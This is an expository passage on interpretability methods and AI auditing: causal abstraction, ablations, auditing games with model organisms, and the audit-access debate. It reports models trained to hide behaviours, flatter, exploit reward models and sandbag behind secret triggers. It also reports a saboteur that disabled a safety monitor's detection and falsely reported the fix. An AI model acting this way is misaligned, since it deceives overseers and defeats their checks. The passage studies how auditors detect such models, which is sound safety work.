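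Researchers usually allow only simple maps from activations to an algorithm's variables, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes every swap on any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
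- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second condition lets the map work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables for that input, and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map has to turn the new coordinates back into activations. Any activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer will work, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The test therefore succeeds regardless of how the network does its own calculation.

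The theorem doesn't apply to the two lending networks because each gives both bad payers the same activations. Transformers are less likely to be exempt for this reason. Sutter and colleagues proved that, apart from rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also tested untrained networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the task was to supply the right name at the end of a sentence. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order or in reverse the second time. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm correctly predicted the result of essentially every swap in the untrained models.

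In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and worse in the third, which seemed to show where the variables were located. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. One algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy with every map tested, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can find it.

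Restricting the map to linear functions made the test informative again. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But using a linear map means assuming that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and researchers have found that models store some information in other ways. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

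An investigator can run two checks without first settling how models store information. The first repeats the search on an untrained copy of the model, where a high score would show that the map is too powerful. The second tests the map on a new kind of input. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the sentences contained only new names.

### Components that compensate for damage

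Even ablating a single component can mislead, because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer in a model recalling facts, another attention layer's effect grew and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many attention heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for only some of the damage.

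Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 1. If an investigator removes the head, the later component stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 3. An investigator who takes 3 as the head's own contribution will underestimate it. The later component's output also rises from −1 to 0, so it looks like a backup compensating for the missing head.

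Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an apparent rescue is usually an opposing force that was already present. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from the normal value, through the midpoint between the values for the two statements, to the value for the opposite statement.

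Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage would do nothing at first and then jump. Of those 68 components, 52 counteracted the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines the researchers fitted to three of the steps predicted the results at two steps in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

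This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but it covers only one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The response also levelled off beyond the range of natural activations. An ordinary ablation tests only one strength of change, so investigators can't use it to tell a backup component from one that was already opposing the ablated component, but they can do so by varying the strength.

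### Activations the model would never produce

A patch combines parts of two runs, and the combination may be one that no input produces. Suppose a layer's activations for one class of input fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such patches eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape. It also reports unnatural activations with three commonly used methods.

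They built a small example in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. Three units feed a score, and the network outputs "A" if the score is positive. To change the output from "B" to "A", the investigator adds the average difference between the two classes' activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
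| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, but in the first case it works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An investigator who looked only at the answer would think the patch used the network's normal route to A. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the answer no longer changed. A patch like this can also seem harmless in every context tested but change the output in an untested one.

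Some unnatural activations are harmless because what is unusual about them doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues reduced the harmful ones by adding a penalty to the search for a map. The penalty keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the swap score. The researchers caution that the penalty reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't remove it.

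Keeping to natural activations also has a drawback, because it rules out some informative tests. In the XOR network, the only way to find out whether the output neuron computes "NOT P" or "Q AND NOT P" is to set both P and Q to 0, which no input does. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the network's ordinary behaviour, but it may matter for predicting how the network will respond to pruning.

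### What published papers claim

Researchers often make claims that ignore these ambiguities. Joshi and colleagues used the three levels of the causal ladder to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording suggested a higher level than the method could support. The gap was one level in 41.1% of claims and two levels in 12.4%. In a typical two-level gap, researchers trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

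The figure depends on how one reads conventional phrases. Joshi and colleagues read "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although many authors may just mean the circuit they found. Accepting such conventions lowered the share to 47%. The scoring also ignored hedges. So the study measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, and its results don't imply that half of the findings are wrong.

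Claude Opus 4.5 made the first set of judgments, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method, 0.56 on the level of the claim, and only 0.11 on how confident to be, so the finding that the first annotator was less confident about claims with larger gaps deserves little weight. The models may also share biases from similar training data.

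Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, these include that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. The single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. Five papers treated a good test score as enough support for a causal claim, and three more partly did so.

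Two coders then classified 30 papers and again found no such section. This is weak further evidence, because they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions is unlikely to appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (0.26 on a similar scale). Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand and don't present them as estimates for the whole field.

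Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features, which researchers often treat as the model's own units. In an experiment that Lin and Liu cite, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Calling these features the model's true units therefore assumes that the choice of autoencoder doesn't matter.

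### What would help an investigator

Better statistics solve part of the problem. Investigators often watch their results come in and stop when the evidence looks strong, which makes ordinary margins of error too small. Asiaee gives margins that stay valid however often the investigator looks. With 1,000 patching runs and 95% confidence, the simplest version gives a margin of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an investigator who fixed the number of runs in advance. A more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments. Investigators need a margin like this when they report the size of a patching effect, but it doesn't help them choose between explanations that fit equally well, such as the 159 matches in the first XOR network, which all had perfect scores.

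*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested when a circuit is likely to be unique, using small networks trained on logic tasks. Wider layers and simpler tasks both led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use few connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. If the same holds for language models, several circuits are most likely when investigators study a large model on a simple task, such as supplying a name, which is the usual practice.

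Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without choosing one. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the explanation. They then measure how often a variant's activations resemble those of its own model more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens only half the time, meaning the models are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

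Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks they built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sort the list and others count duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 between networks that use different sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks. On the name task, earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The score there averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

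This could let an investigator study a small model and apply the result to a large one, but any ambiguity would carry over. If 12 explanations fit the small model, a high score gives no reason to prefer one of them for the large model. The investigator also needs a circuit for each model before making the variants, and that circuit may not be unique.

The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model, which can be enough for an engineer. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by editing activations, and the edit would have been useful even if other edits worked as well. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests carries over to new conditions only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail there. They cite edits to models' knowledge that stop working when someone rewords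 the question.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the question. In all 12 matches that passed every swap in the second XOR network, the second neuron of the first hidden layer encodes whether both inputs are on. An investigator can report this, at least for the formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried, without knowing which match is right. The matches differ on what the first and third neurons encode, so an engineer who wants to remove one of those neurons would need another experiment.

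## Test audits in which the answer is known

People who investigate an ordinary language model can rarely check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. They can then check the auditor's answer, and repeat the exercise with different tools to measure how much each kind of access helps. They call the exercise an *auditing game* and the specially trained models *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

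### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, all based on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours in these models. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

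The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage the models, when asked, confessed on about 9% of test prompts after transcript training and 51% after document training.

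The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models imitated answers with the confessions removed. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it made the models confess less. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

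The auditor was an AI agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. It finished each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model in each configuration, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

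| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically written inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatically written inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically written inputs | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, with inputs the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

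In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent.

The five white-box tools helped much less. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on average. On transcript-trained models with SFT, they raised it from 33.5% to 34.4%. On the models with KTO, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 points worse than agents with chat alone.

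The lead of the black-box tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from the document-trained models, whose training format was close to the raw text they continue in this test. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

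The three best tools need more control than an ordinary chat window provides. The interface has to accept raw text, or let the auditor start the model's answer or insert the markers that open a user's turn. Sheshadri and colleagues compare the agent's chat-only access to what most commercial interfaces offer, so 35.5% is the relevant figure for an outsider with that access. A tool that writes inputs automatically might also help in plain chat, but AuditBench didn't include one.

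The scoring is also generous. An agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones succeeds, but a company that received such a report would have to check all ten. Because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

### The gap between a tool and the agent that uses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

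In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's results to read it succeeded in only 37, because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself. Petri's results did help the agent find a different behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

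The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features in the model's activations related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

When the agent did follow up on the evidence, white-box tools could make a large difference. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained version with SFT, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But two of the automated black-box tools did slightly better, with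 15 each.

AuditBench therefore measures a tool and its user together. The low white-box scores show that this agent gained little from the tools, but a more skilled auditor might learn more from the same activations.

### Games with human auditors

In a blind game at Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective.

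People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that replayed the game many times. A single copy won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the agent won 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. This seems to conflict with AuditBench, but AuditBench's white-box tools did help on one group, document-trained models with SFT, and Marks and colleagues' model had also learned from documents. The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may be too high.

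Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a harder game that AISI announced in December 2025, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which scored well below their true ability on some tasks unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the models' weights throughout, but could train the models only in the second phase.

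After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the auditors probably overstated their suspicions. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

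The auditors mistakenly gave a 95% probability that Yew, one of the five models, was sandbagging, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Yew was a copy of their small reference model, which they knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

The researchers tried ten methods, some of them only after the game:

| Method | Access | Result |
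|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Prompts meant to improve scores | Inputs and outputs | Benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write as the user | Inputs and outputs | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Correct for Cedar, but also set off by harmless habits |
| Probes for sandbagging | Activations | About as useful as deception probes |
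| Adding noise inside the model | Activations | Ambiguous |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have settled the matter |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Weights | Restored both sandbaggers' scores, but improved some benign models too |
| Training on a different task | Weights | Useful only against broad sandbagging |
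| Training against refusals | Weights | No effect on the sandbaggers |

Training on a single correct answer was the most successful method. It raised the auditors' estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try it on the one task where the other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed. A later test showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. But Oak's trigger raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training may have been ordinary learning. One benign model also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. So an auditor who sees a score rise after training can't be sure whether the model was hiding an ability or learned it during the training.

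Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time. The game does show that having the weights doesn't guarantee detection, since the auditors had deception probes that pointed to Cedar but didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

A game at Anthropic the following month went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time.

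The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and a single transcript could give one away. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model switched off the monitor's misbehaviour detection and reported the problem fixed. Cedar's individual mistakes, by contrast, looked just like those of a weaker model. The automated agent's own report still identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence didn't show up in the overall summary and average scores, partly because the benign models also misbehaved erratically. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

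### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

In these games, the auditor mostly has to find out what a model tends to do. That is a fact about the model's function, so an auditor who sends the right inputs can find it without looking inside. White-box tools can help the auditor choose inputs, as the features about AI governance did, but the agent then confirmed its suspicion by chatting with the model. This helps explain why auditors can win such games with black-box tools, even though in theory inputs and outputs often leave the mechanism undetermined. If the copy and split lending networks were used in an auditing game, "it approves everyone with a good repayment history" would be the right answer for both.

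Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether auditors can tell how a model decides in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent received a model's answers to ten random inputs, and in most cases the output of one tool, then predicted the model's answers to other inputs. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

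| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses the model's internals to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. The only white-box tools that reliably helped were relevance patching and a simpler method of the same kind. The researchers found that the other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, and hardly at all whether the decision depended on them.

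Relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it beat the examples alone by about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. But the agent couldn't choose its inputs. An auditor who could change one fact at a time, starting from several different inputs, would see directly which facts mattered. Internal access therefore mainly reduced the number of queries needed in this test, since the rule could be identified from enough inputs and outputs alone.

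Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve an auditor's accuracy. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the auditor already has from that input, the examples and any explanation. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor can already work out the answer without the tool, both I and the gain are zero.

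Even *Pando* grades the auditor on the rule a model follows, not the mechanism behind it. Researchers choose the rule but not the internal steps the model uses to follow it, and Zhong and colleagues don't assume that their models store the rules as explicit decision trees. To grade an answer about those steps, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand to compare shapes, but such networks are tiny compared with a language model.

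### Better tools and more realistic targets

White-box tools may improve. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of additional weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. An auditor needs white-box access to attach these weights to a new model. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best other white-box tool. The 53% and 44% differ from the figures above, probably because Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected an error in their KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. So the 59% doesn't show that the adapter beats automated text completion.

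Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. With the adapter, the replica's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours that exploit reward models' errors, compared with 2 without it. The replica had learned one of the 16 through generalisation, without direct training. But the answers never included the objective that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models. On AISI's two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. Such reports are a useful warning sign, though a single one would be weak evidence.

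It is hard to say whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make a planted behaviour easier to find. But AISI's sandbaggers came from a team trying to defeat the auditors, which could make them harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasoned about its own strategy might be easier to catch, or might adapt and resist.

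In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily it is found. They trained two small language models to show harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed a behaviour about equally often. White-box tools still did far better on some versions than on others. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating one of them. When they mixed the behaviour into a model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how natural behaviours arise, it was usually among the hardest to find.

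We would expect these differences if similar behaviour can come from different internals. They also make a white-box tool's score on models trained in one way a poor guide to its score on others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows that behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking writing and activations.

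The tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested generally did best when they could compare a model's activations with those of a version saved before the behaviour was planted. The tools often did poorly without such a version, and many commercial models have no natural equivalent.

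## What an auditor without the weights can establish

An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has neither the weights nor an earlier version of the model for comparison. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The table lists ten claims about a lending model that writes out its reasoning, with the least evidence that can settle each. "None" means that no evidence anyone could realistically collect would settle the claim for a large model.

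| Claim | Settled by | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this applicant this answer on 3 May | Logs | Nobody has altered the entry |
| The model broke the lender's rules in 0.1% of last month's cases | Logs | The log holds every case or a random sample, and the method of spotting violations is accurate |
| It will break them in at most 0.5% of next month's cases | Logs | Nearly all of next month's cases will be of kinds in the log, and the model will not change |
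| The decision depends on postcode | Input experiments | The applications differ only in postcode, and chance does not explain the different answers |
| The decision never depends on postcode | None | Would need a reason to think that untested applications behave like tested ones |
| This applicant would have been approved under another name | Input experiments | The same version is still available, and it is deterministic or the log includes the random seed |
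| The stated reasoning produced the answer | Input experiments | The auditor can replace the reasoning, and the model treats the new text as its own |
| The model encodes ethnicity and uses it | Internal experiments | The edit changes only the information about ethnicity and activates no dormant pathway |
| The model uses this algorithm and no other | None | Would need a complete list of the possible algorithms |
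| The model has no hidden trigger | None | Would need a limit on what a trigger can look like |

If two applications differ only in postcode and a deterministic model decides them differently, the model's decision depends on postcode. An auditor might find such a pair in a log of complete inputs, but no practical number of pairs can show that postcode never affects the decision.

An auditor without the weights can sometimes establish what a model doesn't receive by reading the code of the ordinary software that assembles its input. If that software deletes the postcode, the model can't read it. But the name of the applicant's local branch might still reveal the district, so the auditor can conclude only that the model doesn't receive the postcode.

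Changing a name can show that the name affects the model's decision, but the model may be responding to ethnicity or to something else the name suggests. Karvonen and Marks could test the claim about ethnicity more directly because they edited the model's activations.

The claim that the stated reasoning produced the answer can also mean two things. It can mean that the answer depends on the text, which an auditor can test by replacing the reasoning. It can also mean that the text accurately describes the model's steps, which has to be tested with internal experiments, like those that contradicted Claude's account of how it adds.

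### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors who can only send queries have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues add that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude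 2 began as white-box attacks on an openly available model, so an auditor who can't get a model's weights may still benefit from having another model's.

One of their examples concerns an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. The auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but some conversations would always remain untested. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations which side the user was on. This reasoning is sound because later steps can't use information that is no longer there. In practice, though, an auditor can only report that the classifiers they tried failed on the conversations they tested.

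Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her audits use all the historical data she can get about how a system treated real people, so she doesn't guess which inputs matter. She agrees that black-box audits don't reveal which component failed or how to repair it, but considers diagnosis and repair a job for engineers. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. In her view, explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense", and a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

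Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are making different kinds of claims. O'Neil's are mostly about what happened to particular groups of people, like the second row of the table. Casper and colleagues want to support claims like those in the last three rows, often before anyone has used the model, when O'Neil's method has no historical data to analyze.

O'Neil mentions Optum, the company behind the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Hospital records were enough to reveal the disparity, which supports O'Neil. Explaining it also required knowing the training target, but not the weights. The training target is outside-the-box information, so the case also supports that half of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

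They do disagree about a system that passes every test for the wrong reasons. The split lending network, for example, treated every applicant correctly until an engineer pruned it. O'Neil could reply that auditors should repeat the tests after any change, and in a comment under the post she says systems need constant monitoring. This seems right for loans, where a lender can discover a mistake and compensate people, but it is a poor answer when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

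White-box access has helped less than Casper and colleagues' argument might suggest. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game had the weights and still misjudged most of the models, and in AuditBench the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. Casper and colleagues do say that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary for rigour but not sufficient. For now, an auditor might often learn more from the training records than from the weights.

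### Access between a chat window and the weights

Auditors often call anything between black-box and white-box access "grey-box", but they don't agree on what it means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not to model internals. A typical example is a company that deploys somebody else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for access to some of what happens inside the system, such as the written reasoning, token probabilities or some activations. A bank with perfect logs of a rented model has grey-box access in the first sense but not necessarily in the second, so it is clearer to say exactly what the auditor can see and do.

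**Complete logs.** The easiest way to improve the logs is to record inputs that are often omitted, such as the system prompt, model version and server. The auditor can then use the logged output rates as if they came from an experiment, but has to trust that the log is complete. The auditor can test this by submitting ordinary-looking applications and checking whether they appear in the log. If 5% of entries were missing at random, 60 planted applications would all appear only about 5% of the time. The test fails if the company can recognise the planted applications. The company can also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would expose later changes but not entries left out from the start.

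If the model samples its answers, replaying an application with its original seed but another name shows whether the model would have approved that applicant. Approval rates give only a range for the probability that it would have. Replaying an unchanged application should reproduce the recorded answer, which lets the auditor check the log. Both kinds of replay require the company to keep the seeds and old versions of the model, with their samplers and numerical settings.

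**Logits.** Suppose a model approves an application 50% of the time under one name and 51% under another. An auditor who sees only the decisions would need about 39,000 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who sees the exact logits would need only one run under each name if the model answers in a single word. If the model reasons at length first, the logits of the final word depend on that reasoning, which varies between runs, so the auditor would have to sample many runs.

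Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend access to token probabilities for a similar reason: they reduce the variance of test results. They also warn that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, as Carlini and colleagues did. A provider might therefore add noise to the logits, and the auditor would need to know how much.

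**Prefilling** lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer, as in AuditBench, or replace its reasoning, if the interface allows it. The auditor has to trust that the interface shows the model's actual reasoning rather than a summary, and that it inserts the new text where the model's own would have been. AISI's report on oversight warns that future models may reason entirely in their internal states. The auditor could then learn nothing about that reasoning by replacing text, and would need an internal experiment to support the claim in the table.

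**Training documents.** Documents are most useful as a source of hypotheses about the model's behaviour, which auditors should then test. For example, Casper and colleagues suggest that a model may have particular social biases if the people who rated its answers during training came from a narrow group. A list of the tests the developer has already run also helps the auditor choose different ones. Testing is needed because documents can be out of date or wrong, a possibility that Rudin and colleagues couldn't rule out for COMPAS, and because a model doesn't always learn what its developers intended.

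Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs those tests on the real model and data. A fairness auditor could develop a patching experiment this way and receive only the resulting changes in the lender's decisions. The auditor would get the same kind of evidence as with white-box access, but would take longer to follow up surprising results.

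The auditor then has to trust that the provider ran the tests on the deployed model and returned every result. Some controls can help. Replacing an activation with its own value should change nothing. Replacing the final activation vector at the last position with the one from another prompt should give exactly that prompt's next-token logits, which the auditor can check with an ordinary query if the interface returns logits. These controls catch mistakes better than fraud, because a dishonest provider could also work out the expected answers. Sharing results also carries a risk for the provider. Casper and colleagues note that some innocent-looking results, such as products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights, and they propose a process for settling disputes over requests for such results.

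**Supervised access on site.** Working in the developer's offices lets an auditor follow up an unexpected finding the same day, question staff, and study the internal systems around the model. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The auditor has to trust that the systems they are shown are the ones in use. Readers can't repeat the work, so they have to rely on the auditor's account and need to know what the developer was able to remove from the report.

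Time limits can undo much of the benefit at any of these levels. Charnock and colleagues say that AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They recommend keeping a model available to auditors after newer versions replace it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the tests.

### What European law lets auditors see

The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act applies its main logging duties to high-risk systems, which include those that judge creditworthiness and job applications. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

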